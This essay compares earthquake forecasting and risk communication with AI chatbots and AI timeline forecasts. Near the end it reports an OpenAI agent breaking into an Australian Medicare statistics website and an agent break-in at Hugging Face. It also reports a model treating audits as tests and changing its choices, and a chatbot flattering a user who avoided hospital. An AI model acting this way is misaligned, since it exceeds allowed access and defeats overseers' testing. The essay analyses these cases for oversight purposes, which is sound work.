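The international commission wanted Italy to publish earthquake probabilities even in quiet weeks. A chatbot answers only when asked, so it depends on an agency to publish the forecast it quotes. But its developer could regularly publish the share of its answers about danger that are wrong, as the National Hurricane Center publishes its own errors after every season. Outsiders such as Gardner and Full Fact have measured chatbots' errors for a few weeks or months at a time. A developer could measure them every night, because software can put the same thousand questions to a chatbot very inexpensively.

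Both people and AI systems should give the base rate when they describe a risk. "A hundred times the usual danger" is misleading from a chatbot or a mayor without a figure for the usual danger. Users also need to know how often the chatbot is wrong, which is easier to measure for a chatbot than for a committee. A chatbot answers enough questions for people to count its mistakes, whereas the experts at L'Aquila met once, for an hour, and nobody could have said how often such meetings reached the right conclusion. The count has to come from similar questions, because a chatbot that is nearly always right about capital cities may still be unreliable about tsunami warnings.

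### Probabilities, decisions and triggers

Jordan wants scientists to estimate the hazard and leave decisions to officials and residents. A chatbot can't only estimate the hazard, because someone who asks whether to sleep at home wants a recommendation. But it can ask each resident how much trouble or expense a precaution would be and what harm it might prevent, which no seismologist could do for a whole town. Two families on the same street face the same chance of an earthquake, but the family in a cracked masonry house may have good reason to leave even if their neighbors in a sound wooden house don't.

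To apply this practice, a chatbot should give everyone the agency's probability and vary only the advice. Auditors could test this by posing as residents with different houses, ages and levels of fear, and checking whether the probability changes. Without this rule, two neighbors who got different answers couldn't tell whether the difference came from their houses or from a mistake like Grok's during the Kamchatka tsunami.

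Fixed triggers suit AI only partly. Japan's triggers work because JMA can establish an earthquake's magnitude within hours, other seismologists can check it, and nobody can manipulate it to stay below the 7.0 threshold. A rule that a chatbot must show any official warning in force for the user's area, whatever the question, would have the same advantages. Triggers based on an AI model's capabilities are weaker because the developer often runs the tests and can train the model with them in mind. Companies have also been slow to commit to such triggers. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI called for slower AI development but named no concrete measures, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

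### Reassurance and corrections

At L'Aquila most of the scientists said nothing in public, while De Bernardinis reassured residents. A chatbot answers almost any question, even when it has no current information, and its training may have rewarded guessing. The rule against filling gaps in information with reassurance therefore matters even more for a chatbot than for an official, who can decline an interview. A chatbot should follow the rule by saying that it has no current forecast rather than by refusing to answer, because residents who get no answer will ask someone else, as they turned to Giuliani in 2009.

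Fast correction also applies to AI, and a chatbot company could deliver corrections better than JMA can. If it keeps conversation logs, it could find everyone who received a false all-clear and send the correction only to them, without setting off a second alarm on millions of phones. Noticing the mistake is harder. Reporters could document Grok's false statements about Hawaii because it made them in public replies on X. If it had made them in a private conversation, only the person who believed them would have seen them.

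### One model in millions of conversations

Most countries have one official source of earthquake information, though the public may also hear from other sources. *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication* argues that the television stations and newspaper that attributed De Bernardinis's interview to the scientists share responsibility for the bad communication, a point missing from the higher courts' judgments. Because those reports were public, any seismologist who disagreed could have answered them, but experts cannot do the same when an AI system gives advice that only one person has seen.

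A chatbot can also argue against each doubt a user raises, whereas De Bernardinis gave one interview and could not respond to a skeptical viewer at home. By Winters's account, ChatGPT praised him for staying out of the hospital when he mentioned that others thought he should go. The same ability could help someone who mistakenly believes that small shocks use up the energy, because a chatbot could explain the error at any hour and answer follow-up questions.

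People who ask the same AI model can also all get the same mistake at once. Suppose 10,000 people in a town ask for advice on the same night, and each has a 1% chance of getting a false all-clear. If they ask separate human advisers whose mistakes are independent, about 100 people will get bad advice, and the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. Now suppose they all ask the same model, and the 1% is the chance that it reads an outdated page and gives everyone the same false all-clear. The average is still 100 people a night, but on 99 nights out of 100 nobody gets bad advice, and on the remaining night all 10,000 do.

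Such a failure is also easy to miss in testing, because after 50 emergencies there would still be a 60% chance that it had never happened. Real chatbots fall somewhere between the two cases, as Grok's contradictory answers about Hawaii show. A developer can correct one model for everybody, which nobody could do with thousands of separate advisers.

### When people's reactions change the outcome

Japan's 2024 advisory led people to cancel hotel bookings and hoard supplies, but it had no effect on the fault. The cost-loss rule relies on this, because it treats the probability as fixed. A more general version uses p₀ and H₀ for the probability of a disaster and the harm it would do if nobody acts, and p₁ and H₁ for the same quantities if people do act. A precaution that costs C is then worthwhile when

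C < p₀H₀ − p₁H₁

For an earthquake, p₀ and p₁ are equal, so the right-hand side is that probability times the loss prevented, which gives the ordinary cost-loss rule. They can differ for elections, markets and crowds. Suppose a chatbot tells a bank's customers that the bank has a 2% chance of failing this week, and so many withdraw their money that the chance rises to 30%, though each may have acted sensibly. If the bank then failed, the 2% forecast would look far too low, even though it might have been correct had nobody heard it. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when drivers avoid a road where they expect a traffic jam.

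An AI system that advises on such questions therefore has to consider how many people will get the same advice. Seismologists don't have this problem with the hazard itself, so their methods for checking forecasts don't help much with it.

### A probability with no record behind it

Warnings about AI itself are the hardest case. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The figure looks like an aftershock probability, but it has a very different basis:

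| | Larger earthquake after Manhattan Beach | AI better than top experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 5% | 35–65% |
| Time window | One week | About 14 months |
| Base rate for that window | Roughly 1 in 600 | None |
| Past cases to learn from | Dozens of earlier sequences | None |
| Could a warning change the outcome? | No | Yes |

(The base rate of 1 in 600 assumes one such earthquake in the Los Angeles Basin every 12 years, as the gap since 2014 suggests.)

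Lifland and colleagues had no past cases to count, so they extended current trends. Their largest single piece of evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was making progress at about twice its historical rate. It would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2 raised to the power 0.8. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives factors of 1.2 and 2.4.

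They then used several methods to estimate when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. The central estimates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. These dates are fairly close, but several of the methods rely on data about the same company, so they could all be wrong together.

The forecast had also changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had barely moved and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they found that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration METR now estimated. They published the result and asked readers to point out mistakes, but could not settle on why the model had been wrong. Reasenberg and Jones also had to correct their aftershock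 model, but they could check the corrected figure against how often larger earthquakes had followed smaller ones in southern California, whereas AI forecasters have no such frequency to check against.

The AI Futures Project followed one part of the commission's advice to Italy when it tentatively planned to publish new forecasts every quarter, whichever way the evidence moved (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). All three updates in 2026 moved the dates earlier. Three changes in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time by chance, so this is only a weak sign that the forecasts lag behind events.

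Even the outcome will do little to test the figure. If AI passes the top experts before 2028, the result will favor a forecast of 65% over one of 35% by less than 2 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favor the lower figure by the same ratio, unless governments or companies have slowed development, in which case it won't count. Anyone with a new earthquake model can at least test it against established benchmarks, and *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) devotes a section to them.

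AI forecasters also disagree about how AI will develop, not just about the numbers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the idea of a very fast takeoff. The forecasters at Bombay Beach gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 30, but they all expected earthquakes to trigger other earthquakes.

A court faced a similar lack of precedent when critics claimed that a particle collider might create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that traditional risk assessment works badly for such experiments because it relies on experts' calculations and ignores how uncertain those calculations are. It also warns that the way people frame the question can protect an experiment from challenge. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, but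 there is no comparable natural evidence about AI that outperforms human experts.

The 35 to 65% range is still useful for deciding on precautions that take little money or effort. If a precaution is worth taking at a probability of 1%, it is also worth taking at 35% or 65%, so the exact figure hardly matters. Earthquake forecasts are better tested, but their probabilities are often so low that a small error can change the decision.

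The range is less help with expensive measures, because AI that beats experts might do great good or great harm. A decision also requires the chance of harm if such AI arrives, and there is no record from which to estimate that either. Lifland and colleagues follow their forecast with a call for the industry to pause or substantially slow its work. Kokotajlo also took his case to the US Senate's disaster management subcommittee in September, according to the AI Futures Project. Jordan would keep the forecast and the recommendation separate, and a reader who doubts the case for a pause may well discount the probability too. But a seismologist can give a probability to a civil protection department and expect it to decide what to do. AI forecasters have few such offices to turn to, which is a fair reason for them to say what they think should happen.

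### Tests that a model can recognize

A fault behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

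A model can also recognize a test without saying so. Anthropic therefore had an investigator examine the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and credits the company for measuring this at all, but objects that the measurement gives little idea of how the awareness changes what the model does.

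If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its test results can understate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all tests, but never in the 43% it recognizes as tests. Its rate in the remaining 57% is then 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%. If those tests resemble ordinary use, the true rate is less than twice the measured one, which is a small correction compared with the uncertainty in most earthquake forecasts. But the tests a model fails to recognize may not resemble the situations in which it would behave worst, and in that case nobody can say how large the correction should be.

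### Earlier comparisons with natural hazards

Other writers have compared AI with earthquakes and other disasters, mostly in essays and talks. *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that the San Francisco Bay Area is right to prepare for earthquakes and otherwise carry on, because restraint cannot slow the buildup of strain on a fault. The essay says AI differs because people are building it and could hold back. This is the most important difference between the two, though the essay overstates it slightly, since people cause some earthquakes by injecting wastewater underground and regulators can limit that. AI Forecast Ledger reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model over safety concerns, which suggests that AI companies can hold back but doesn't show that any forecast caused the delay.

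*Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* (Maharaj, 2025) proposes measures such as off switches, warning systems, quarantine procedures and zones without AI. Most of these are more like strengthening buildings than forecasting earthquakes. They would limit the damage whether powerful AI arrived in 2027 or 2040, so they don't depend on a forecast, which would have to be fitted to a record of past events that doesn't exist. They still have drawbacks, and someone would have to show that an off switch works before anyone relied on it.

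The forum post *AI as a natural disaster* offers the comparison to persuade people who are new to the subject. The comparison may persuade them, but it provides no evidence about how likely an AI disaster is. It could also mislead them, because people rarely hold anyone responsible for a natural disaster, while AI systems have developers who could be held responsible.

Two other pieces ask whether people would respond to a clear warning event, such as a serious accident that fell short of catastrophe. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* doubts they would, because political groups now get such different information. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects the response to be minimal or even harmful, and compares it with the response to COVID. The earthquake record is more encouraging, since Japan created its Hokkaido-Sanriku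 advisory after the Tohoku disaster and Italy built a national forecasting system after L'Aquila. But both reforms followed disasters that killed hundreds or thousands of people, and Italy still kept the forecasts from the public.

### Who finds out when an AI system goes wrong

People in L'Aquila felt the swarm, and millions of people in Japan heard the false alarm in October 2026, but when an AI agent does something dangerous, its developer may be the only one who knows. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health system, and retrieved non-public data. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public about it three months later, on 23 September.

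Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay through emails and text messages that the government released. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it, OpenAI emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

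Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI apologized for both the breach and its response, and said the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of its public products. In its email, OpenAI had offered to brief the agency and said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records. Albanese then described the company as constructive and open, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

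A search through billions of runs could easily take weeks, so the delay before 12 August is understandable. The next four weeks are harder to excuse, since by then OpenAI only needed to contact the agency. Someone must also be ready to receive a warning, as shown by the government's own nine-day delay and California's slow relay of its earthquake council's advice in 2009.

The agent cannot feel shame or go to prison, so any penalty has to fall on people or companies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalize AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. A government review also suggested making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. A reporting deadline would be a fixed trigger like Japan's, but it can start only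 when the company looks for the incident and finds it. A company could therefore comply by not looking, unless the regulator also required regular searches.

The people best placed to notice a problem usually work for the developer. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also gives the researchers' account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni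 believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and they write in their joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers did. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. The researchers fear that how OpenAI has talked about the firings will discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Seismologists had a similar fear after L'Aquila, but the threat to them came from prosecutors who thought experts had told the public too little. Most of those experts worked outside the department they advised, whereas the three researchers worked for the company whose models they studied. The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise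 to let outside safety monitors into the company, which would give someone else a chance to see the evidence.
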